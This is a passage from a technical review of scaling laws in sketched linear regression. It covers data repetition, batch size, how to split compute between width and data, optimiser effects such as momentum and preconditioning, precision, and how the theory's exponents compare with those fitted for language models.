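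The table is for a very wide student with a = 2, b = 1.5, γ = 1 and 10,000 examples. It sets constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms and fluctuation.

| Passes | Steps | Active directions | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 8.5 | 85,000 | 292 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 21.5 | 215,000 | 464 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
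| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 0.018 | 0.316 | 0.334 |

The theoretical limit, N^(a/b), is about 215,000 steps, or 21 passes. By then the bias has fallen from 0.1 to 0.046, but the variance has grown to the same size, so their sum is only 15% below its value after one pass. With more steps, the variance exceeds the bias. At 10,000 passes the student has as many active directions as examples, and the variance is of order σ² for any sample size, which is the noise plateau of the fully converged fit.

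The advantage of reuse grows slowly with sample size. With 100 million examples, the sum is 0.0101 after one pass and 0.0041 after about 180 passes, the best number. The limit on the number of passes rises from 21 to 464.

Training on reused data matches training on fresh data only up to a constant factor. Ten passes over 10,000 examples give the same bias, 0.056, as one pass over 100,000 fresh examples. The variance is 0.032 with reuse and 0.003 with fresh data, so bias and variance add up to 0.088 with reuse and 0.059 with fresh data.

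The logarithms also have a large effect here. With a stepsize of 1/log₂N and the halving schedule, the student would need about 7,500 passes to activate 464 directions. Lin and colleagues hope to relax the stepsize requirement, which is a technical condition of the proof, and they show that a constant stepsize also works for gradient descent.

Reuse improves the data exponent only if the student is wide enough and the target hard enough. A student of width 100 has activated all its directions after about 10,000 steps, which is one pass in the example. To benefit from all 21 passes, the student needs a width above N^(1/b), here 464. If b is between a and a + 1, the target is too easy for reuse to improve the exponent, because N^(a/b) is smaller than N and one pass with a well-chosen stepsize already gives (b−1)/b.

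Lin and colleagues simulated a case with a = 2, b = 1.5, σ² = 1 and 10,000 input directions, averaging over 100 draws of sketch and teacher. They went through the sample in order rather than drawing from it at random. With a student of width 1,000, the error fell as the number of examples N grew, with exponents close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for about N^(a/b) steps. These exponents are hard to tell apart over a short range, since a tenfold increase in data separates the two error curves by only 21%. Below a certain number of passes, the student did as well as one trained on fresh data for the same number of steps. With 100,000 examples, enough for width to be the limit, one-pass and multi-pass training gave the same width exponent, close to 0.5.

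### Time, data and width as separate limits

Bordelon and colleagues study the same kind of student under gradient flow on a fixed sample, so their model has no fluctuation. The error δ in the student's full weight vector changes as

dδ/dt = −(SᵀS)·(XᵀX/N)·δ

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The first matrix has rank at most M and the second at most N, so part of the error never changes, however long training lasts. Finite time has a similar effect, because after time t the student has learned only about t^(1/a) directions. Whichever of t^(1/a), N and M is smallest sets the number of learned directions k, and the loss is about k^(1−b). When time is the limit, the loss falls as t^(−(b−1)/a). When data or width is the limit, it falls as N^(1−b) or M^(1−b), for targets below the ceilings discussed earlier.

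Here the data limit is N directions, whereas Lin and colleagues find that reuse stops helping at N^(1/b), because their labels are noisy. With noiseless labels, only the signal that the student misses disturbs the fit. When the student has learned k directions, this adds about k^(1−b)·k/N to the risk, which is less than the missed signal until k reaches N. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and 10,000 noiseless examples, training would keep helping for about 10,000 passes.

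Wider students also learn faster in this model. The model's equations have the same form as the equation for the threshold κ, with a frequency in place of the ridge penalty, so training for a time t acts roughly like a penalty of 1/t. The student learns direction i at a rate of about λ_i·(1 − d/N)·(1 − d/M), where d is the number of directions learned so far. With plentiful data and d = 50, a student of width 100 learns at 50% of the speed of an infinitely wide one, and a student of width 1,000 learns at 95%.

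Reusing examples also creates a gap between training and test loss. Each time the student revisits an example, its prediction moves toward that example's label by an amount of order 1/N. These corrections add up on training examples but not on new ones. The gap starts at order 1/N and grows over time, more slowly for larger samples. Bordelon and colleagues simulated it with 128 examples, a = 1.25 and b = 1.5. For students wider than 128, the training loss fell exponentially toward zero while the test loss levelled off. The test loss can also fall and then rise again, which is a reason to stop early or to regularise.

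### Why averaging students is a poor substitute for width

One can also use extra computation to train several students with different sketches and average their predictions. With unlimited data and training, averaging lowers the approximation error from the sum of i^(−b)·q_i to the sum of i^(−b)·q_i², where q_i is the share of direction i's signal that a student loses. Only widening the students reduces the remaining error.

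For power-law spectra and b < a + 1, averaging an infinite ensemble of students multiplies the error of a single student by (a + 1 − b)/a. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and width 100, this lowers the error from 0.278 to 0.209, but a single student of width 200 has an error of 0.197. Bordelon and colleagues likewise found in simulations that, at fixed computation, a wider model did better than a larger ensemble.

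The average student keeps the same share of each teacher weight as an infinitely wide student with a ridge penalty of κ. In the linear model, an ensemble therefore cannot have lower expected risk than an infinitely wide student with the best penalty.

### Batch size

Networks usually average the gradient over a batch of examples at each step. Chen and colleagues work out the effect for the sketched student with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In one pass with batches of constant size B, there are T = N/B updates, and the risk above σ² is of order

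M^(1−b) + (γT)^(−(b−1)/a) + min{M, (γT)^(1/a)}/N

with logarithms left out. The bias depends only on the number of updates. Larger batches leave fewer updates, which raises the bias and lowers the variance.

Whether this exchange helps depends on the target. For a = 2, b = 1.5, γ = 1 and 10,000 examples, using batches of 16 instead of single examples doubles a wide student's bias from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers its variance from 0.01 to 0.0025. The student gets worse because the bias was already the larger part. For b = 2.5, where the variance is larger with single examples, batches of six bring both to about 0.004, as a stepsize of 0.16 did before. Batching needs only a sixth as many updates as the smaller stepsize, and the examples in a batch can be processed in parallel.

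Batch sizes may also change during training. Chen and colleagues weight each update by its influence on the final risk, meaning how much of its noise remains at the end of training. In the variance, they replace B with an effective batch size, the reciprocal of the influence-weighted average of 1/B. If updates with batches of 4 and updates with batches of 16 each have half of the total influence, the effective batch size is 6.4.

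For a fixed number of updates and a fixed total of examples, the best batch size for each update is proportional to the square root of its influence, so an update with four times the influence gets a batch twice as large. In simulations with 512 examples and 64 updates, this rule lowered the one-pass variance to 68% of its value with constant batches. Using small batches early and large ones late raised it by 50%. That schedule uses its largest batches in the decay phase, when the stepsize is already small, whereas the influence peaks around the end of the constant-stepsize phase. The rule requires knowing the covariance of the features, so it is more useful as a benchmark for practical schedules than as a schedule to use directly.

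When training reuses the sample, for a given number of updates, the batch size affects the fluctuation but not the bias or variance of gradient descent. Drawing batches of B examples without replacement from the N in the sample multiplies the fluctuation by (N − B)/(B(N − 1)), which is close to 1/B for small batches and zero for a full batch. The theorem behind this requires γL·log N to be below a small multiple of N, so it does not cover the runs in which reuse improves the data exponent, where γL is far above N.

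### Repeated text in language models

The classic experiments on repeated text are those of Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion tokens. They summarised their results by replacing the N of the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data,

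N·[1 + R·(1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))], with R of about 15

By this formula, each further repetition of the text adds less, and any number of passes is worth at most about 16 times the original data. The formula can't represent a loss that rises with repetition, although some of the runs showed such a rise. In the formula, the value of a repeat also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

In the linear theory, by contrast, the limit of N^(a/b−1) passes grows with N. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also finds a limit that grows with N, in a model without label noise. Each example contains a single feature, and feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(−c), where c is between 1 and a. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−a), because rarer features also have smaller values. A sample of N examples contains about the first N^(1/c) features, and the student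 can't learn the others however often the sample is repeated. Repeated passes therefore help as much as fresh data up to about N^(a/c−1) passes and add nothing after that. With a = 2, c = 1.5 and 10,000 examples, the limit is again 21 passes, here because the sample contains no more features to learn.

Yan and colleagues then trained a 0.3-billion-parameter language model on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens for up to 100 passes, and compared it with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. They recorded the number of passes at which repeated training was worth only three quarters as much as fresh data. This number rose linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size. Five datasets over a tenfold range can't distinguish logarithmic growth from growth as a small power of dataset size, but they do contradict a limit that stays fixed as the dataset grows.

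Size matters too. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In this report's notation, with L the total number of tokens processed, their simplest law is

loss = R* + c1·M^(−a1) + c2·L^(−a2) + P·(passes − 1)·M/N

This formula has the structure of the multi-pass law in linear regression. Repeated tokens reduce the third term as fresh tokens would, but repetition adds a separate penalty term that shrinks as N grows. The formula fits their runs much better than the effective-data formula does, and also fits the 2023 runs better.

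*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each run on repeated text with a run of the same size and length on fresh text. Repetition raised the loss by about 0.02·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1)·M/N. Four passes at 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01, which agrees with the 2023 finding that four passes add almost no loss. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300.

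With the data fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the data grew in proportion to the model, it stayed near 4 on web text. The linear theory correctly predicts the decrease with fixed data, since wider students learn faster and so begin to overfit sooner, but it does not reproduce the size of the effect. In the linear model, the variance grows with M only until the width exceeds the number of active directions, and with the number of passes only after that, so it is never proportional to both, as z is.

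About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same tokens ended with a higher loss than that single pass. This bears on the earlier question of whether repetition makes the variance visible or the model just learns less from repeated text. Learning less could slow the improvement but not reverse it, so these runs suggest an added error that behaves like variance. None of these studies measured the variance itself by training on several samples.

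Replaying each portion of the data many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset repeatedly. The linear theorems do not cover this effect of order because they assume random draws.

Regularisation reduces the harm from repeating training examples in language models, as it does in ridge regression. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%. It also raised the loss in single-pass training, where there was little overfitting to prevent.

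In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. At the standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes. With weight decay up to 32 times the standard value, the loss fell steadily with model size M, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. The gap to that limit shrank as M^(−1.02), close to the M^(−1) that linear theory predicts for the approach to a plateau when data are scarce.

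Kim and colleagues' result on ensembles conflicts with the linear model. Averaging models of 300 million parameters, trained on the same tokens from different random seeds, lowered the estimated limit to 3.34, and to 3.27 when they chose the weight decay and number of passes for the ensemble. Three such models already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble of linear students cannot do this if the single wide student has the best penalty. Kim and colleagues point to an explanation from earlier theory in which each network learns only some of the useful features and different networks learn different ones. A student with fixed features lacks this mechanism.

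## How should a fixed compute budget be divided between width and data?

Suppose a team has more fresh examples than it can afford to train on, so that computation is what limits it. Each step of one-pass SGD predicts with M coefficients and then updates them, so a run on N examples costs about

C = M·N

operations, up to a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the compute of language models in this way, and Lin and colleagues do the same for the sketched student. For a given C, a wider student sees fewer examples.

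### Balancing approximation error against bias

When b is at most a and γ = 1, the main terms in the joint one-pass law, ignoring logarithms, are the approximation error M^(1−b) and the bias N^(−(b−1)/a). At fixed cost, widening the student lowers the approximation error and raises the bias, so the best split is near the width where they are equal. Their sum at that width is at most twice the minimum, because at any other width one of the two errors is larger than their common value.

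Setting them equal gives M = N^(1/a), the number of directions that one pass has time to learn. A narrower student wastes training time, and a wider one has coefficients that it never puts to use. Combining this with M·N = C gives

- M ≈ C^(1/(a+1))
- N ≈ C^(a/(a+1))
- error ≈ C^(−(b−1)/(a+1))

For a = 2, b = 1.5 and a budget of a million, the rule gives 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples. The table compares this split with others, with σ² and all constants set to 1.

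| M | N | Approximation | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.056 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.43 |

Error rises slowly away from the best split. An equal split of 1,000 and 1,000 gives about 15% more error than the rule's split, but the gap grows with the budget, reaching about 34% at C = 10^9. Halving both errors takes four times the width and sixteen times the data, or 64 times the compute.

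The split depends on a but not on b, which affects only how much the error falls. With a flat spectrum, the split is nearly even. For example, when a = 1.2, M grows as C^0.45 and N as C^0.55.

For targets with b between a and a + 1, noise limits the number of directions worth learning to N^(1/b), and the student needs no more coefficients than that. Lin and colleagues obtain

- M ≈ C^(1/(b+1))
- N ≈ C^(b/(b+1))
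- γ ≈ C^((a−b)/(b+1))

and an error of order C^(−(b−1)/(b+1)). For a = 2, b = 2.5 and C = 10^6, this means about 52 coefficients, 19,300 examples and a stepsize of 0.14, with approximation error, bias and variance all near 0.003. The stepsize matters less than it seems to, because at this width any value from 0.14 up to a constant gives an error of the same order. In both cases N ≈ M^max(a,b), so the number of examples always grows faster than the width.

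### Why converged models call for equal growth

Maloney and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow together, since a converged student with noiseless labels learns about one direction per example. This differs from the recommendation for one-pass training because their analysis doesn't count training steps toward the compute budget. In one-pass training, each example provides only one step, and direction i takes about i^a steps to learn.

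The difference disappears if we count the converged student's training steps. It needs about M^a steps to converge along its weakest direction. With full-batch gradient descent and about as many examples as coefficients, each step takes about M² operations, so the total is M^(a+2). For a = 2 and M = 100 that is 10^8 operations, a hundred times as many as one pass that reaches an error of the same order. If SGD draws single examples from the same small sample, the total is M^(a+1), the same as for one pass. Reusing examples therefore reduces the data needed but not the compute. Solving the least-squares equations directly takes about M³ operations, fewer than SGD when a exceeds 2, but this option exists only for linear models.

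Making several passes over a smaller dataset can be worthwhile because it saves data. In the running example, ten passes over 1,000 examples use as much compute as one pass over 10,000. The bias is the same, but the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so their sum rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Four terms instead of two

Paquette and colleagues studied in 2024 how the best width depends on the data and the target, including cases that the two-term balance does not cover. The parameters of their model are the data complexity α = a/2, the target complexity β = (b − a)/2, and the width M. The student is the same sketched model as before, with Gaussian inputs. The teacher weights are fixed at j^(−β), and the labels are noiseless. The student is trained by one-pass SGD with a constant stepsize and small batches.

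Without label noise, the randomness of each step comes from the student's own error. Paquette and colleagues therefore write the loss at any time as what gradient descent on the true risk would leave, plus the leftover noise from every earlier step, in proportion to the loss at that step. For a above 1, solving this equation gives a loss that is of the order of the sum of four terms:

- approximation error, M^(−min(a, b−1))
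- bias, N^(−(b−1)/a)
- distortion, N^(−(a−1)/a)/M
- SGD noise, N^(−(2a−1)/a)

With a random sketch, the approximation error can't fall faster than M^(−a), however easy the target. The sketch also causes the distortion, which appears only when b exceeds a + 1. It spreads a little of the signal from the strong directions over the student's weak ones, where learning is slow. After the student has learned k directions, the error from the part of this spread signal it hasn't learned is about the input variance beyond direction k, divided by M. Substituting k = N^(1/a) gives the distortion term. When k reaches M, this term equals the approximation error, M^(−a).

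The noise term is left over from the first steps, when the loss is large and every update is noisy. By the end of training, this noise has faded along the learned directions but remains along the others, where its total is of order Σ_{i>k} λ_i², or k^(1−2a). It exceeds the bias only if b > 2a.

### The seven phases

Paquette and colleagues divide the plane of α and β into four phases according to which terms shape the loss curve. Phase I has three subphases and phase IV has two, which makes seven regions, the "4+3" in the paper's title. The table lists the regions in terms of a and b, with widths and losses given as powers of the budget C.

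| Phase | Region | Terms that balance at the best width | Width exponent | Loss exponent | Example: a, b → width, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 1, b < a + 1 | bias, approximation | 1/(a+1) | (b−1)/(a+1) | 2, 1.5 → 0.33, 0.17 |
| II | a > 1, a + 1 < b < 2a | bias, distortion | (b−a)/b | (b−1)/b | 2, 3.5 → 0.43, 0.71 |
| III | a > 1, b > 2a | SGD noise, distortion | 1/2 | 1 − 1/(2a) | 2, 5 → 0.50, 0.75 |
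| Ib | a < 1, b < a + 1 | bias, approximation | 1/2 | (b−1)/2 | 0.8, 1.5 → 0.50, 0.25 |
| Ic | a < 0.5, b > a + 1 | bias, approximation | (b−1)/(a²+a−ab+2b−2) | a times the width exponent | 0.4, 2 → 0.57, 0.23 |
| IVa | 0.59 < a < 1, b > a + 1 | SGD noise, approximation | 1/2 | a/2 | 0.8, 2.5 → 0.50, 0.40 |
| IVb | 0.5 < a < 0.59, b > a + 1 | SGD noise, bias | (b−2a)/(a²−3a−ab+2b) | (1−a)(b−1)/(a²−3a−ab+2b) | 0.55, 2.5 → 0.61, 0.30 |

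In phase I, the model's capacity limits the loss. The best width is the one at which the budget runs out just as the student has learned all it can represent. For a above 1, this is the balance derived earlier.

In phase II, the limit comes from the distortion introduced when the sketch embeds the features. Training slows once this distortion dominates, and Paquette and colleagues found that it is never optimal to train through that part of the curve, because the compute is better used for extra width. With a = 2, b = 3.5 and C = 10^6, training to capacity would use 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples and give a total risk of about 0.00021. Stopping early gives about 370 coefficients, 2,700 examples and a total risk of about 0.00012.

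In phase III, SGD noise slows the student's learning until the noise falls to the level of the distortion. The two are equal when N = M, whatever the exponents, so width and data should grow at the same rate. The noise takes some time to exceed the bias, so Paquette and colleagues warn that a small simulation in phase III can look like phase II.

Paquette and colleagues state that their laws hold up to the scale at which label noise becomes the limit, after which more compute or width brings no benefit. This limit applies to their constant stepsize. A decaying stepsize removes it, but noise can still change the best split. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and C = 10^6, the best width without noise is 100 coefficients, with errors of about 0.001. With σ² = 1, the best width is the 52 found above, with errors near 0.003.

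### Spectra with a below 1

Paquette and colleagues also cover the case a < 1, which the theorems of Lin and colleagues exclude. In that case, the number of input dimensions v grows in proportion to the width M, and the largest stable stepsize shrinks as M^(a−1).

This shrinking stepsize explains the even split in phase Ib. The student's weakest direction has an eigenvalue of about M^(−a), so learning it takes about M^a/γ = M steps, for any a. With a = 0.8 and M = 1,000, the eigenvalue is 0.004 and the stepsize about 0.25, so the student needs about 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues' rule approaches the same split as a falls to 1, so the two theories agree at that boundary.

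Below a = 1 the distortion term never matters. For easy targets, in phase IV, the noise from SGD competes with the approximation error or, in the narrow phase IVb, with the bias. In IVb the noise is so large that the budget is better spent on width than on examples. The largest stable stepsize is optimal in every phase except IVb. A smaller stepsize, tuned to the budget, merges IVa and IVb into a single phase. For a = 0.8 and b = 2.5, tuning raises the loss exponent from 0.40 to 0.42 and the width exponent from 0.50 to 0.52. Single-example batches are optimal in every phase.

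If b were below 1, the approximation error would not shrink as M and v grow together, and no power law would appear.

In phases Ib, III and IVa, which cover a large part of the plane, the best width grows as C^(1/2). Hoffmann and colleagues found the same exponent for language models, and Paquette and colleagues suggest that it may be universal. The match is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the three phases have different loss exponents and arise from quite different data. Phase III occurs only with a very easy target and noiseless labels, while the other two occur only when the spectrum is so flat that the input variance diverges. Phase Ia also has a width exponent close to one half when a is near 1.

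### How well the exponents can be measured

Paquette and colleagues simulated students with 200 to 12,800 coefficients, and their equation for the loss closely matched the SGD runs. They then measured the exponents the way Hoffmann and colleagues had for language models. On the boundary between phases II and III, at a = 1.4 and b = 2.8, the best loss fell with an exponent of 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. Two fitting methods gave width exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against a predicted 0.5.

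The exponent alone does not determine the best width for a given budget. In one phase I case with a budget of 10^7, the best student had about 6,400 coefficients and saw only about 1,600 training examples. A student with 1,600 coefficients had too little capacity, and one with 51,200 had too little time to train.

Exponents also settle slowly. Paquette and colleagues report that widths above about 1,000 bring the exponents within 0.05 of the theory, but the measured exponents were still drifting in runs that used a full day on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Near the boundary between phases IVa and IVb, the drift can last over extremely long ranges. Paquette and colleagues warn that scaling laws fitted to experiments may therefore describe a slope that is still changing.

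Paquette and colleagues prove their laws for a deterministic approximation of the sketch's random matrix, and rely on numerical evidence that the two agree. The proof also requires a > 1/2 and b < 3a + 2, and it does not cover the lines between phases.

### Momentum that adapts to the width

Paquette and colleagues expected the algorithm to have little or no effect in phases I and II, but two of them later took part in work that found otherwise. In that work, *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) analyse the same noiseless model with momentum, a common addition to SGD that keeps a running average of past gradients and also moves the weights along it.

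Engineers usually decay old gradients in the momentum average at a fixed rate, often 10% per step. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this gives the same exponents as plain SGD. Momentum with a fixed decay rate acts like a larger stepsize and improves only the constants.

DANA lengthens the memory of its momentum during training. At step t, it shrinks the running average of past gradients by a fraction proportional to 1/t. This long memory can make training unstable, so the step along the average has to be small. DANA-constant sets that step to the ordinary stepsize divided by a multiple of M, and the momentum has no visible effect until about step M. But only about t^(1/a) directions are active after t steps, and dividing by that number instead of M is enough for stability. DANA-decaying does this, and its momentum helps almost from the start.

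Both versions of DANA reduce the bias as longer training would. In the formula for the bias, DANA-constant replaces N with about N²/M once N exceeds M, and DANA-decaying replaces it with N^(2−1/a). For a = 2, M = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, plain SGD learns about 100 directions, DANA-constant about 316 and DANA-decaying all 1,000.

Faster learning makes a wider student worthwhile. The table gives the best split for a = 2, b = 1.5 and C = 10^6, with constants set to 1.

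| Method | Width exponent | M | N | Approximation error and bias, each | Compute needed to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1/(a+1) | 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 64 times |
| DANA-constant | 2/(a+3) | 250 | 4,000 | 0.063 | 32 times |
| DANA-decaying | (2a−1)/(a²+2a−1) | 370 | 2,700 | 0.052 | 25 times |

The loss exponents are 0.167, 0.2 and 0.214. DANA-decaying improves on SGD for every target when a is above 1, but the gain shrinks to zero as a approaches 1. Below 1, neither version changes the exponents, and Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any such method could. For easy targets and steep spectra, with a above about 2.6, DANA-decaying trains fast enough that it is worthwhile to continue past the distortion until the approximation error limits the student. This is never worthwhile with SGD.

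Noisy labels would reduce these gains. In the example, the bias under DANA-decaying falls as N^(−0.375), but no algorithm can achieve an exponent above (b−1)/b = 0.333 from N noisy examples, which is the exponent of the best regularised fit. The best possible loss exponent under a compute budget is therefore (b−1)/(b+1), or 0.2 here. DANA-decaying would also need a smaller stepsize or a decay at the end to avoid learning noise.

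Ferbach and colleagues simulated 84 combinations of α and β. In the comparisons they plot, loss exponents were within 0.09 of the theory and width exponents within 0.13. They also trained two-layer LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on web text. Because a is unknown for such a network, they made the momentum step decay as t^(−κ) and varied κ. Training diverged for κ below 0.6, had better loss exponents than SGD between 0.6 and 0.9, and matched SGD from 1.0 upward. The linear model has the same three regimes. The best κ was 0.7, which in the linear model would correspond to a ≈ 1.4, though they say it is unclear what this number means for an LSTM.

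Sign-based methods change the exponents in fewer cases. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) finds that SignSGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, has a steeper compute-optimal law than SGD where gradient noise is the bottleneck. The paper conjectures that Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, follows the same law, and its simulations of Adam are consistent with this. Ferbach and colleagues found that Adam with a cosine schedule appeared to scale like SGD in their example.

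### Preconditioning

Preconditioning addresses the problem of weak directions more directly. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges its weak components, so that the model learns all directions at more similar speeds. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured how this affects the way loss falls as width increases.

Their students fit random ReLU features of 1,000 Gaussian inputs to a target made of 100 other such features. They trained students with 25 to 5,000 coefficients on 10,000 to 50,000 examples, and fitted the exponent using widths of 200 and above. The iterative methods ran for 2,000 full-batch steps. The natural gradient, which equalises all directions, is equivalent here to solving the regression directly. A matrix-sign method, which equalises them partially, stands in for Muon, a recent optimiser for large networks.

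| Method | a = 1.25 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Diagonal preconditioner (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Matrix-sign (stand-in for Muon) | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

The advantage is small for flat spectra and grows as the spectrum steepens, up to a = 2.5. The methods also ranked in the same order in a test with 5,000 input dimensions.

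However, the gap is probably not a difference between two scaling exponents. For a = 2, 2,000 steps of gradient descent at the stepsize they used should learn only about 55 directions, fewer than the number of coefficients in any student in the fit. In the linear theory, the loss of such students levels off as width grows because training time limits what they learn. Consistent with this, the loss after gradient descent at a = 2 and width 5,000 was 86% above that of the best fit, and a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 81% of the variation in the loss at a = 2 but only 25% at a = 3. Ramani and Jain accept that the limited number of steps explains part of the advantage. If the number of steps had grown in proportion to M^a, gradient descent would have reached the same width exponent, but with more computation.

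Their comparison also omits the compute needed for the preconditioner. The direct solve takes about M²·N operations, so the natural gradient's advantage per coefficient is not an advantage per unit of compute.

Experiments on language models have not settled whether the choice of optimiser changes the slope. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), replacing AdamW with Muon raised the fitted width exponent from 0.156 to 0.186 but lowered the data exponent from 0.280 to 0.207. When the fit is extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, Muon does worse than AdamW. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found compute exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a new variant of Muon. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 1.55 times less compute, and the variant with 2.01 times less, so the gain was in the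 constant factor. However, that fit set the irreducible loss to zero, which flattens every slope and would hide moderate differences.

### Precision as a third resource

Training with fewer bits per number reduces the compute each operation takes but adds rounding errors, so a team can also trade precision against width and data. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for the sketched student with an isotropic teacher (b = a), trained by one-pass SGD with a constant stepsize and iterate averaging.

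They round the inputs, the sketch, the features, the coefficients, the predictions and the gradients at random, so that every rounded number is correct on average. They consider two kinds of error. Floating-point formats have steps that grow with the number, so the variance of the error is a fraction ε of the number's square. Integer formats have equal steps, so the variance is the same for large and small numbers. In both cases the risk is at most of order

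σ² + M_eff^(1−a) + N_eff^(−(a−1)/a) + floor

where the effective width M_eff and effective sample size N_eff shrink as rounding gets coarser.

With floating-point rounding, M_eff equals M, because the rounding errors shrink along with the signal in the weak directions and the spectrum keeps its shape. Suppose that a = 2 and every rounding operation has ε = 0.01. Then N_eff is about 91% of N, a minor loss, but the floor could be as high as order 0.03. An exact student with a budget of 10^6 would have an approximation error and a bias of 0.01 each, so a floor of 0.03 would be larger than either. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound contains the square of 0.03, about 0.0009, so the floor lies between 0.0009 and 0.03, up to constants.

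The bounds imply how precision should grow with compute. For a = b = 2, the error under the best split falls as C^(−1/3), and the floor has to fall as fast. Each extra bit in the fraction of a floating-point number quarters ε. One extra bit is therefore enough for every 64-fold increase in compute if the floor is proportional to ε, or for every 4,096-fold increase if it is proportional to ε². The number of bits grows only logarithmically with compute, so the exponents for width and data do not change.

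Integer rounding does more damage than floating-point rounding because it adds equal noise to all directions, which overwhelms the weak ones. The damage depends on the rounding variance relative to the student's weakest eigenvalue, M^(−a). For a = 2, if only the features are rounded, with variance 0.00001, M_eff in the upper bound is 99 at width 100, 211 at width 316, and 99 again at width 1,000, where the floor is also of order 1. At fixed precision, extra width beyond a certain point is therefore wasted or harmful. Keeping the floor in line with the falling approximation error takes 1.5 more bits for each doubling of the width, compared with half a bit for floating-point numbers under the same upper bound.

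Zhang and colleagues connect the two cases to earlier experiments on networks, in which integer formats appeared to shrink the model and floating-point formats appeared to add a separate loss term. Their upper bound contains the reduced effective width but their lower bound does not, which they attribute to their method of proof. The simple formulas also assume that rounding the features does not change the eigenvectors of their covariance. Without this assumption, the bounds gain a penalty that depends on the ratio of the student's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

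In the simulations, the fitted width exponents were 0.50 for a = 1.5 and 1.01 for a = 2, and the data exponents were 0.34 and 0.50, all close to the theory. However, the rounding errors in these runs were small, and by the formulas they reduced the effective sample size by at most about 9% and the effective width by only about 1%. The simulations confirm that the exponents hold under mild rounding, but they hardly test how fast coarse rounding shrinks the effective width.

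## Do the predicted exponents match those of real networks?

In the linear model, a and b determine both exponents of the Chinchilla law. Researchers have fitted those exponents for language models many times, but measuring a and b in a large model takes too much computation. We can instead find the a and b that would produce the fitted exponents and check whether the theory allows them.

### The fitted exponents

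Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) made the most recent fits in *Skaling*, using the three-term law on two sets of language models. On Farseer, a set of 404 runs from 2025 with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, they obtained a1 = 0.27 for parameters and a2 = 0.24 for tokens. On 134 runs of their own, with up to 4.9 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.34 and 0.31.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit had exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and an R* of 1.69. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed from Hoffmann's study and obtained exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

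In each fit the two exponents are close together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose that every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, N = r·M, and that both exponents equal p. The law then becomes

R* + (c1 + c2·r^(−p))·M^(−p)

and the data determine only the sum in brackets. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the fit becomes ill-conditioned as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. They trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. Fits to runs off these fixed-ratio lines predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. By their criterion, Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio enough, from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, but 13 of the 24 published designs they checked did not.

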